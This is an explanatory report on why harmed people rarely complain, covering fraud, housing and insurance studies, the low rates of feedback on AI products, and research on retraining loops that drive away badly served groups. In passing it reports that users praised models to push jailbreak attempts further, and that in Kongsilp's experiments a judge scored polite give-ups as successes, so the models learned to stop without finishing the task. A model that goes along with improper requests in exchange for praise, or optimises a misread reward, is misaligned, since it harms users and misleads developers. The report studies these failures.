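Raval tested the first explanation by comparing small losses with large ones. Someone who loses $40 may never notice, but someone who loses over $2,000 almost certainly will, and has good reason to find out where to complain. If lack of information explained the gap between areas, the gap should be smaller for large losses. He also compared complaints to government agencies with complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private. If people were avoiding the government, the gap should be smaller for the bureaus.

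| Fall in complaints per victim as the share of residents goes from 0% to 100% | Black share | Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with small losses ($30–$110) | 52% | 76% |
| Cases with large losses (over $2,000) | 80% | 47% |
| Complaints to government, seven cases | 82% | 58% |
| Complaints to the bureaus, seven cases | 51% | 71% |
| Complaints to government, Ideal case only | 70% | 58% |
| Complaints to the bureaus, Ideal case only | 63% | 74% |

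When people had lost more, the gap for Black areas was larger, which counts against lack of information as the explanation. The gap for Hispanic areas was smaller but still substantial, so lack of information could account for some of it. The cases also attracted different people, since the large losses all came from business opportunities and coaching.

Distrust of government does not explain the gaps well either. Across seven cases, the gap for Black areas was larger for government complaints, but the mix of agencies and bureaus varied greatly from case to case. In the Ideal case, another payday-loan fraud, complaints were split fairly evenly between agencies and bureaus, and the gaps were similar for both. National surveys also found that Black and Hispanic Americans trusted government officials at least as much as white Americans did.

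In the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. Raval suggests that some victims feel shut out of society and doubt that a complaint would help people like them. He calls the evidence for this limited. He did not measure victims' trust, and he reached this explanation partly by ruling out alternatives.

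People who expect little from complaining may also be right. The CFPB describes a study by Charlotte Haendler and Rawley Heimer that found complaints from poorer areas with larger African American populations were less likely to end with the company paying money. Under the decision rule, those lower odds could keep even a trusting victim quiet.

Surprisingly, the data don't support the idea that a language barrier kept Hispanic victims from complaining. As the Hispanic share of an area's population went from 0% to 100%, complaints per victim fell by 45% where 10% of residents spoke a language other than English, but rose by 20% where half did. These estimates are imprecise, partly because areas with many Hispanic residents usually have many Spanish speakers too. The FTC also accepts complaints in Spanish. In the invented deployment, people who write in a second language complain less, but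 a real developer would have to check whether this is true of its own users.

### An easier complaint form

Most fraud victims never report the fraud to the authorities. Grosz and Raval cite a survey in which only 5% said they had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. In October 2020 the FTC tried to raise that number by replacing its online complaint form. The old form had seven steps, and people could not describe what happened until the sixth. It also told them early that the FTC could not resolve individual complaints. The new form had two steps, first asked people what happened, and explained how a report could help protect the community.

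Michel Grosz and Raval compared complaints just before and just after the change, which nobody outside the agency had expected. Online complaints rose by 28%. The number of visitors to the site did not change, so the whole increase came from people who would have started a complaint anyway and now finished it. Complaints also became 36% shorter and easier to read, which may mean the new form helped people who found writing difficult.

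After the redesign, more complaints came from areas with a low predicted chance of complaining. But the increase was, if anything, smaller for Black and Latino consumers than for white and Asian consumers, so the racial gaps did not close. Grosz and Raval take this as evidence that alienation matters more than difficulty. The redesign doesn't fully settle the question, because it changed the message as well as the effort required, and only people who visited the site saw either change. Someone who thought complaining was pointless would have had no reason to visit and find out the form had improved.

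A chatbot developer that simplified its feedback form could get a similar result. The developer would receive more reports, mostly from people who were already trying to send one, and might take the increase as a sign that it was now hearing from everyone.

### Cold flats in New York

Few organisations have a list of the people they have harmed. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, tried to predict harm instead. They studied heating and hot water complaints to 311, New York City's line for non-emergency problems. They trained a model on violations the city recorded between 2013 and 2016, using building features such as age, boiler, ownership and property value. They then used the model to predict which of about 140,000 rented buildings were likely to have a violation in the winter of 2016–17, and compared the predictions with tenants' complaints.

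In 19,317 buildings, or 13.8%, the model predicted a violation but no tenant complained. In 7,498, or 5.4%, tenants complained although the model predicted no violation. The silent buildings were in neighbourhoods with lower rents and incomes, more unemployment, larger minority populations and more people with limited English. Neighbourhoods with more complaints than expected had more white, Asian, elderly and highly educated residents.

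The true number of silent cold buildings is probably much lower than 19,317. The model's predictions work out to violations in about 24% of buildings, but the city had recorded them in only about 5% during the three earlier winters. Kontokosta and colleagues call the model's 75% accuracy modest, and they had no independent record of which flats were cold. If inspectors mostly visit buildings after a complaint, the violation records would also miss cold buildings where tenants never complained.

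Another weakness of the comparison between neighbourhoods is that it sets buildings with a predicted violation and no complaint against buildings with a complaint and no predicted violation. These differ in physical condition and property value as well as in how tenants behave, and cheap buildings tend to stand in poor neighbourhoods. Comparing silent and complaining buildings that all had a predicted violation would have been a better test. The study suggests that similar buildings can produce very different numbers of complaints, but it is weaker evidence than Raval's about who stays silent. Other researchers estimate reporting rates from duplicate reports of the same incident, which avoids the need to predict the harm.

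### Denied insurance claims

Patients usually find out when their health insurer refuses to pay, so ignorance of the harm is less of a problem here, but very few of them appeal. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal website where people buy their own insurance. In 2024 insurers denied 19% of claims for care from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or about 85 million claims. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about 0.3%. The true number may be slightly higher because the government does not publish counts below 10.

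KFF says that insurers upheld 66% of the denials that patients appealed, but it also reports that they upheld 165,863 of 262,982 appealed denials, which is 63%. It does not explain the difference. By those counts, insurers reversed about 97,000 denials, or 37% of those appealed.

Patients choose whether to appeal, so that 37% can't be used to estimate how many of the 85 million denials were wrong. Those who appeal may have stronger cases, larger bills, or a doctor who helps with the paperwork, and any of these could make their success rate higher than other patients' would have been. Some of those who gave up may have had equally good cases but been too ill to pursue them.

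Many of the other denials probably did little harm. Administrative problems, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, accounted for 25% of the reasons insurers gave, and a lack of medical necessity for only 5%. A doctor's office can sometimes send in a new claim and get it paid, but the original still counts as a denial. The appeal rate is also higher when counted by person instead of by claim. In a 2023 KFF survey, one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance said they had filed a formal appeal.

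Many patients also don't know that they may be able to ask for an independent review after losing an appeal to their insurer. Only 34% of people with marketplace plans knew this. People with these plans requested at least 5,881 such reviews in 2024, about 4% of the number of appeals they had lost.

KFF's figures show how rarely people challenge a denial, whether a person or a program made it. Insurers already use automated systems to process claims, and some tools now use AI, but the figures do not separate the denials that involved AI from the rest. The low appeal rate is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of any AI system an insurer uses.

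Judging from the appeals alone, the share of all denials that insurers would reverse on appeal could be anywhere from about 0.1%, if they would have upheld every denial that nobody appealed, to 99.8%, if they would have reversed every one. To narrow that range, somebody would have to review a random sample of the unappealed denials.

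## What feedback AI products receive from their users

Users of AI products rate very few of the answers they get. Programmers at Google, for example, rated about 0.6% of a coding assistant's answers in 2025. Developers can find several times as much feedback in follow-up messages, such as corrections and thanks, but only from users who send them.

### How often users rate answers

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied an assistant built into the software that Google's programmers use to write code. It had more than 10,000 users over nine weeks. The researchers randomly sampled 372 users from those who had made more than ten requests. These users sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of the assistant's answers (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%).

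The ten-request minimum was meant to exclude people who were only trying out the assistant. It would also exclude someone who left after three bad answers, so the sample is of little use for studying people who gave up early.

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports higher feedback rates for an older chatbot, which Meta put on a public website for adults in the United States. Visitors liked 4.0% of the larger model's 9,197 messages and disliked 3.0%. They liked 3.4% of the smaller model's 15,088 messages and disliked 3.2%. Overall, they rated about 7% of messages, more than ten times the share at Google. The website invited people to share their chats to help AI research, and many probably came to test the bot, whereas Google's programmers had work to finish.

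These percentages depend heavily on whether the researchers count answers, conversations or users. The same 200 ratings at Google cover 0.6% of answers and 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues don't say how many people gave them. The 120 rated conversations could have come from 120 different people, which would be 32% of users in the sample, or from only a few. Conversation length matters too, because a longer conversation gives a person more chances to rate something.

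Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *DRIFT* that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, but they don't say which product or period this covers. In the 2023 survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, by contrast, 84.2% of 526 ChatGPT users had used at least one of its feedback features. That figure includes anyone who had ever used one, and the researchers had tried to recruit people who had.

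People may also respond much more often when someone asks them to. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports a small trial of an AI agent for analysing genetic data, in which researchers asked participants for feedback on each completed analysis. They received 96 responses for 111 conversations, or 86.5%. An analysis could take several conversations, so the response rate per analysis may have been higher. But these participants, unlike ordinary customers, had agreed to take part in a study.

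| Product | Feedback counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant, 2025 | Thumbs rating | 0.6% | About 36,000 turns |
| Google's coding assistant, 2025 | At least one thumbs rating | 2% | About 6,300 conversations |
| BlenderBot 3, larger model, 2022 | Thumbs rating | 7.0% | 9,197 bot messages |
| BlenderBot 3, smaller model, 2022 | Thumbs rating | 6.6% | 15,088 bot messages |
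| ChatGPT, 2023 | Any built-in feedback, ever | 84.2% | 526 survey respondents |
| Genomics agent, 2026 | Response to a request for feedback | 86.5% | 111 conversations |

### Finding feedback in ordinary conversation

People often react to an answer in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* sorts these reactions into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer left out.

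Nam and colleagues looked for such reactions with sentiment analysis, which means using a program to judge whether a text sounds pleased or displeased. Their method had four steps:

1. Skip the first message of each conversation, because the user has not yet seen an answer.
2. Ask a language model to label each later message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive.
3. If the label is negative, separate the user's own words from any error message pasted in with them, and label the user's words again. Without this step, the model often mistook a pasted error message for an angry user.
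4. Turn the labels into scores of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and average them over the conversation.

The program labelled about 7% of all messages negative and 1% positive. Together, these were 13 times as many messages as the thumbs ratings covered. One programmer wrote "Thanks, that fixed the build error", and another wrote "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!".

The program missed some reactions. Nam and colleagues sampled 50 messages from each category and labelled them by hand. The program's labels matched theirs for 85% of the negative messages, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones. It labelled about 75% of all messages neutral. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, nearly a fifth of all messages contained a reaction it missed, more than twice as many as it found.

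A bigger problem for detecting silent exit is that about a third of the conversations, or 2,100, consisted of a single message, which left the method nothing to analyse. These would include any programmer who read one bad answer and closed the window. Negative conversations were also longer, averaging about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. Longer conversations have more chances to include a negative message, but the program also seems to have mostly detected frustration in people who kept trying.

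Nam and colleagues also point out that a programmer can be annoyed by a correct answer she doesn't understand, or pleased with one that contains a subtle mistake.

### How common is conversational feedback?

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely, even for the same logs. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models, from people who got free access in return for sharing their chats. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that found feedback in just under 4% of these conversations. Wang and colleagues describe a dataset of 88,920 WildChat conversations, of which GPT-4 labelled 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. They also cite an earlier study that found feedback in about 30% of conversations.

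*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports the highest rates of feedback. It examined just over 100 conversations message by message, some from WildChat and some from LMSYS, a set of logs from a website where people compare chatbots. In both sets, more than half of the messages after the first contained feedback. The definition of feedback was broad and included any rephrased request. The LMSYS conversations were also reused from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them, which would raise the figure for that set.

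Programs are much worse than human readers at recognising this feedback. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini label the same conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that the human readers had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. The program's errors may affect any count made this way as much as the users' actual feedback does.

### Which requests attract praise or criticism

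The same researchers then took 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to criticism and 1,000 chosen at random from each set of logs, and compared them using automatic labelling. In both sets, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones. The researchers read some of them and found that people tended to praise the model for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many were attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), in which users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

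WildChat users seemed to praise good work more often than LMSYS users did. Requests that led to praise scored highest for quality among WildChat users and lowest among LMSYS users. The quality score includes how specific and demanding a request is. A developer who treated praise as a sign of a good answer would learn different things from the two groups.

Criticism was easier to interpret because refusals made up less than 3% of answers in every group, so people were mostly criticising answers the model had tried to give. In LMSYS, the requests whose answers were criticised were slightly worse than average, which suggests that unclear requests caused some of the bad answers. The researchers found no such difference in WildChat.

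Even accurate criticism from one user may not apply to others. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback about what she wants, but another person who asks for one may want cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a language model which pieces of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it chose 47.9% of them. A human checker reviewed 165 of the model's decisions and agreed with 86.1%.

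These problems may help explain the mixed results when the WildChat and LMSYS researchers used the feedback for training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised, showing it either the criticism or only the original request, and trained two small models on the rewrites. On a test of short questions, one of the models, Vicuna, did better when trained on rewrites that used the criticism. On a test of longer and harder requests, both models did worse with those rewrites, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before the training. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute part of user feedback's apparent failure to automated judges, which often miss the improvements.

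### Why users give up on correcting a chatbot

To find out why people give so little useful feedback, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people for 30 minutes each. Eleven were experienced chatbot users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included school teachers, retired people and domestic workers, mainly used chatbots for things like medical questions and clothing advice.

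The researchers compared the accounts with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which ask speakers to be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. They identified four barriers, each involving both the chatbot and the user:

- **Common ground.** The chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user has to keep restating it or start again. Ten of the 16 people described this kind of failure.
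- **Verifiability.** The chatbot makes things up, and checking takes so much effort that users skip it.
- **Communication.** The chatbot rarely asks what the user means, and the user struggles to explain what is wrong. One person said, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it".
- **Informativeness.** The chatbot does too much or too little, and the user replies with something like "try again", which gives it little to work with.

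Most people began by repeating or rewording their request. If that failed, they started a new chat, tried a different chatbot, or accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves. One person stopped giving feedback if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice. Another gave up on a task if it wasn't working within 15–20 minutes. A third said that if a type of task had taken seven prompts in the past, they probably wouldn't try it again.

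All five inexperienced users tended to give up, and they often didn't know they could give feedback. One said of ChatGPT, "It never asked me to".

Much of this withdrawal would be hard to recognise in a log. A restarted chat looks like a new conversation, and a user who takes away a poor draft to fix it looks much like one who is happy with it. A user who stops attempting a task leaves no message about it. These behaviours fit the earlier decision rule, because correcting the chatbot takes effort and often fails, and users have easy alternatives.

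Sixteen interviews can reveal why people give up, but not how common each reason is. The researchers also identified the barriers from the interviews with the eleven experienced users, and used the other five to check whether those barriers applied more widely.

### An interface that makes feedback easier

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot interface that lets users highlight part of an answer and comment on it, compare versions, undo changes, and open a side panel of clarifying questions generated by the model. Twenty people each did one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT, in random order.

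| Feedback from the 20 participants | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Messages that said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Messages that were clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All of these differences except the one in clear wording were statistically significant. Two people restarted their conversation with ChatGPT, and nobody restarted one with FeedbackGPT. But people were not significantly more satisfied with the results, and nine of the 20 felt the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

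The experiment is weaker evidence about people who leave. Participants had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, and the researchers excluded two people for unfinished tasks and failed attention checks. The researchers recruited all 20 participants through technology companies and universities, and all were fluent in English and had used chatbots before. Three of the barriers were also rare in these tasks. With ChatGPT, the researchers found each of them in less than 5% of turns, compared with 54% for verifiability problems. The tools made feedback more detailed among people who stayed, but nobody has shown that they would keep people who would otherwise have left.

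### What a rating button lets people say

A thumbs-down records that a user disliked something, but not which sentence was wrong or what happened because of it. BlenderBot 3 followed each thumbs-down with a menu of reasons: off topic or ignoring me, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam or ads, and other. The man whose benefits chatbot wrongly told him not to report his job would have to choose "nonsensical or incorrect", as would someone who received a garbled joke. BlenderBot 3 also sometimes asked what it could have done better, which let people explain.

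In May 2023, ChatGPT offered users a text box for feedback, with checkboxes based on whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that by May 2024 a list of categories had replaced the text box. In their survey, 76.0% of respondents had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, but only 29.0% had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance or report a technical fault. Raising a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives.

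Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the interface encourages quick, individual judgments about performance and discourages feedback from groups. Suppose several people at an advice centre notice that a chatbot keeps giving migrants the wrong deadline. Each of them can rate the answers they receive, but they can't use the buttons to report the pattern together.

Users also rarely learn whether their feedback made any difference. Only 11.2% of the 152 people who had written comments said they had received a follow-up or update from OpenAI. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues criticise thumbs buttons for not showing people how companies use their ratings.

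Users who do rate a product may score it too generously. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI interviewer questioned people just after they had used a chatbot and also asked them for a score. Many gave a perfect 5. The researchers also generated scores automatically from the interview answers, and these were more spread out, with a significant number of 1s and 2s. The automatic scoring may have been too harsh, but people may also find it easier to describe a disappointment than to give a low score.

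Other people don't always agree with users' ratings. Shuster and colleagues asked paid workers to judge BlenderBot 3 messages that users had already rated. The workers agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes. Three workers judged each message, and it counted as disliked if any of them disliked it, which made it easier to agree with users' dislikes than with their likes.

### Which users give feedback?

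There is little evidence on which users give feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that frequent ChatGPT users, especially daily ones, were more likely to use the thumbs buttons, and that people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak (0.17 and 0.15, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Comment writing also varied somewhat by region (0.19). Otherwise, demographic groups gave broadly similar types of feedback.

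If the pattern for frequent users holds more widely, ratings will underrepresent people who try a product once or twice and leave. But the researchers warn that their results don't generalise to all ChatGPT users. They recruited through their own social media accounts, forums for AI enthusiasts and a paid survey site, where they accepted only people fluent in English. Among respondents who reported a barrier to using ChatGPT or giving feedback, the most common barriers were language and internet connection, even though this recruitment probably excluded many people with the greatest language difficulties.

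The other studies don't fill this gap. Nam and colleagues do not break down ratings by the programmers' experience or first language, and *Feedback by Design* has only five inexperienced users, too few to generalize from. Complaints about fraud and cold flats differ by race, income and neighbourhood, but nobody has shown that feedback on AI products differs in the same way. Pressing a thumbs-down takes much less effort than filing a fraud report and offers no hope of getting money back, so different people may do it. None of these studies tests whether people writing in a second language give less feedback.

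The mix of people who rate may also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues found that rated conversations with Claude increasingly showed signs of user vulnerability between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more willing to talk about their troubles, or whether different people were choosing to rate. They suggest that the model may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people rated it for those mistakes and emotional conversations became a larger share of the ratings. A developer could then see more distress in its feedback even if its users were no more distressed.

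## What happens when a model is trained on the feedback that remains

When badly served users leave, they stop supplying training examples. A model retrained on data from the people who stayed may serve the departing group even worse and so drive away more of its members. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes this cycle mathematically and proposes a way to prevent it.

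### The retention loop

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. Each example counts equally, so a group that supplies a tenth of the examples gets only a tenth of the weight. A speech recogniser can therefore score well overall while often misunderstanding people with an uncommon accent.

Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the worse a model serves a group, the more of its members leave. From one round of training to the next, the size of group k changes like this:

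λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ(θ(t))) + bₖ

αₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t+1) / (sum of λ(t+1) over all groups)

- λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t.
- θ(t) is the model trained on the data from round t.
- Rₖ(θ(t)) is the average loss of that model on group k.
- ν is the retention function, which gives the share of users who stay. It falls as the loss rises.
- bₖ is the number of new users who join group k each round.
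- αₖ is group k's share of all users, and so of the training data.

An invented example shows the equation at work. Suppose a model has one setting, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. A setting of 0 suits group A perfectly and a setting of 1 suits group B perfectly. Each group's error rate is half the square of the distance between the setting and its ideal, so the average error is

½ × [αA × θ² + αB × (1 − θ)²]

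This is lowest when θ equals αB, group B's share of users. Everyone who gets a wrong answer leaves, so ν(R) = 1 − R. Each round, group A gains 16 new users and group B gains 4.

In round 1, group A has 800 users and group B has 200, so training produces a setting of 0.2. The error rate is ½ × 0.2² = 2% for group A and ½ × 0.8² = 32% for group B. In group A, 784 users stay and 16 join, so the group remains at 800. In group B, 136 stay and 4 join, so the group shrinks to 140.

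| Round | Group A users | Group B users | Group B's share | Group A error | Group B error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 20.0% | 2.0% | 32.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 140 | 14.9% | 1.1% | 36.2% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 807 | 93 | 10.4% | 0.5% | 40.2% | 4.6% |

Overall accuracy rises from 92% to 95.4%, while group B's accuracy falls from 68% to about 60%. Group A gets better answers, but much of the overall gain comes from counting fewer members of group B. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about the 2018 model. If the example continued, group B would shrink to about eight users, half of whom had just joined.

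The total number of users also falls, from 1,000 to 900, which might alert the developer. But if the product were attracting more new members of group A, the total could rise throughout.

### When a fair start becomes unfair

The groups do not have to start at different sizes. Hashimoto and colleagues considered groups of equal size with equal losses and asked whether a small imbalance would grow. For a broad class of loss functions, it grows if

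S > K × (1 − ν(R)) / |ν′(R)|

where K is the number of groups, R is the loss they share, and ν′(R) is the slope of the retention function, or how sharply people leave as the loss rises. S measures how much the groups' losses change when the mix of training data shifts slightly. In one of their examples, two groups have ideal settings of −1 and 1, the loss is the squared distance, and retention is e to the power −R. S is then 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so any imbalance grows until the model serves only one group.

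S is large when improving the model for one group makes it worse for another. A large language model can learn several dialects at once, so the loop may be weaker in it than in a model with one setting.

In another simulation, a classifier sorted points into two classes. Two groups each began with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 more per round. One dividing line worked well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. Random variation gave one group slightly fewer examples, and retraining then favoured the other group. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

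### Training for the worst-served group

As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising the worst loss that any sufficiently large group could suffer. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but must choose αmin, the smallest share of users a group can make up and still be protected. Training then minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a certain distance of the original. The permitted distance is (1/αmin − 1)², so protecting smaller groups means allowing more extreme reweightings.

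In practice, the trainer picks a threshold η and minimises the average of (loss − η)², counting only examples whose loss is above η. If η is 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.2 contributes nothing, one with 0.6 contributes 0.01, and one with 0.9 contributes 0.16. Training concentrates on the worst errors, so a badly served minority has more influence than its size alone would give it.

In the simulation, this method kept accuracy at about 80%, and a group that made up only 1% of the data still got 75%.

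Protecting the smaller group can raise the error rate for the larger one. In the example with groups A and B, a setting of 0.5 minimises the worst group's error, at 12.5% for both groups. Group B keeps its 20% share, but overall error rises from 8% to 12.5%, and 895 users remain after the first round instead of 940. A company that looked only at the next round's numbers would have little reason to make the change.

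Hashimoto and colleagues then tested the method with people, using text autocomplete. They trained systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, mixed in five proportions, with both average-loss and worst-case training. Paid workers retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with the help of one system, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would use its suggestions for their own writing. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the user groups would change over time.

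In those simulations, worst-case training raised median satisfaction for the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for the other group. However, no user actually left, because the researchers calculated retention from the yes-or-no answers. They also assigned workers to a dialect whether or not they spoke it. The experiment supports the idea that worst-case training can please people typing in a minority dialect, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would keep using the product.

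The method can also protect the wrong examples. Training may concentrate on some very hard cases from a group that is well served on average. Deliberately bad data can also look like data from a struggling minority. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the groups it protects may differ from those that have historically faced discrimination.

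Later researchers have applied the idea to recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience* (Wen, Yi and colleagues) found in a simulation that training to minimize average loss widened the performance gap between user groups. *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation* (Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of worst-case training, two of which require the developer to label each user's group.

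An autocomplete developer can measure the loss on every tweet because the tweet contains the right next word, but a benefits chatbot's log doesn't contain the right answer. If the chatbot's developer treats the absence of a complaint as success, a harmed user who says nothing has a recorded loss of zero, and worst-case training doesn't account for the harm to her. In the invented deployment, that would happen to 1,188 of the 1,200 harmed users in group B.

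### Fairness rules and the reasons people leave

In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) asked whether common fairness rules would stop a group from shrinking. They studied yes-or-no decisions about two groups under four rules: using the same cut-off for both groups, approving the same share of each group, wrongly approving the same share of those in each group who should be refused, and giving both groups the same average loss.

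When errors drive people away, only the equal-loss rule reliably keeps the groups in proportion. Under the others, Zhang and colleagues proved that a group whose share starts to fall can go on falling. If each group's retention rate settles at π and β new users join it each round, the groups end up in the ratio

users in a / users in b = (βa / βb) × (1 − πb) / (1 − πa)

Suppose that each round, equal numbers join each group, but group a keeps 90% of its users and group b keeps 60%. Group a eventually has 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 times as many users as group b, or 80% of the total.

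Equal loss works in this case because it makes the groups' departure rates equal. If people leave because a lender rejected them, correctly or not, the developer needs a different rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a fairness rule requires knowing how people respond to decisions, which is hard to learn from people who leave without explanation. In their tests on synthetic data and a standard income dataset, they had to assume how people would respond.

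A developer could make a similar mistake by trying to equalise complaint rates between groups. The benefits assistant's two groups already complain at almost the same rate, so this would change little despite the sixfold difference in harm.

The same deployment shows that the loop can be slow. If harm rates did not change and new users kept arriving in the original proportions, then under the formula, group B's share would eventually fall from 10% to about 9.2%. Most people who leave the assistant were never harmed by it, so the extra departures change the mix of users only a little.

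### Evidence from real users

The loop operates only if poor service drives people away and their departure makes later models worse for people like them. *Stay or Stray* (2026) offers some evidence from recommender systems. It models a majority and a niche group whose members visit more often when the recommendations suit them better. In the real interaction data used to fit the model, users with niche preferences left disproportionately often, which is consistent with the theory. But people with unusual tastes could also be harder to keep for other reasons.

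*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a more direct test of the first half of the loop, an experiment that redirected some of recruiters' attention to overlooked job seekers on a job-matching platform. The estimated odds of leaving fell by 4.4% among people who had previously received no approaches from recruiters and by 5.2% among those who had received one or two. They rose by 1.5% among those who had received more. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show whether better service kept the overlooked users. Neither study isolates the effect of departures on later models.

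### Small models that learned every night

Feedback can also mislead training when users stay. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this with small language models that learned every night from simulated users' reactions, in 127 runs lasting up to a year.

In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each day went like this:

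1. The model attempted 30 shopping requests.
2. After each attempt, a simulated user reacted, sometimes by saying nothing.
3. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to become lessons.
4. At night, training on those lessons adjusted a small set of added weights, while the original model stayed fixed.
5. The updated model took an exam on 50 requests that it never trained on, and started the next day's work.

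Kongsilp varied how the shopping model's work was judged. Some runs used the true outcome, as scored by WebShop, which a real developer would rarely have. In others, the model judged its own work. In a third group, a separate language model read the user's reaction without seeing what the shopping model had done. Kongsilp built three versions of this separate model and kept each fixed during the runs.

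| Judge | Simulated user | Exam score on day 14, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Either kind | 60–63 in every run |
| The model itself, without the user's reaction | Plain | Average of 27 |
| First reader | Plain | 34–59 in four runs, 6 in one |
| Second reader | Realistic | 55 and 57 in two runs, 3 or below in three |
| Third reader | Realistic | 53–60 in four runs, 0 in one |

The untrained model scored about 13. Models that judged themselves improved to an average of 55 in the first week, then lost much of the gain. Five models that could see the user's words when they judged themselves ran for a year and ended with an average score of 5.

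### Polite users who gave up

The plain user either stayed silent or said something that matched the result. The realistic user had a personality and might complain, thank the model for trying, reply vaguely or move on without comment. When the model bought nothing, this user gave up half the time, often politely.

The second reader scored some of these polite give-ups as successes, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. In one case, a user asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the user said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave the attempt 100 out of 100, and it became a lesson. In each collapsed run, the model had learned from one to three such give-ups that night. From then on, the models mostly failed, and 96–100% of all the lessons in those runs came from failed attempts.

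"Collapse" here means only that the models learned to stop before buying. The collapsed models bought something in 4% of exam tasks, compared with 19% for the untrained model. Training on true outcomes raised the rate to 99%, with little change in how well the products matched the requests. A collapse might look different, or happen less easily, in a task that required a subtler skill.

Across the first-, second- and third-reader experiments, seven of 20 runs learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or below. Of the other 13 runs, 12 ended at 28 or above, and the one that ended lower had never learned from anything. In a larger comparison of 97 runs, those that learned from a higher share of failed attempts also tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp acknowledges that this comparison is partly circular,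 because a model that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first-night comparison is stronger evidence because all the models started at about the same level.

### A reader that waits for a clear verdict

The third reader first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and scores the verdict only if it is clear. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for trying do not count, and the model learns nothing from them.

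On 2,622 recorded reactions, the new reader mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous one. It also missed more real approval, counting 59% of plain acceptances as success instead of 70%. Four of the five runs came close to the true-outcome runs by day 14. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on its first night.

The scores of the four successful runs then fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although only 2–10% of their lessons came from failed attempts. By day 60 they did no better than models that judged themselves.

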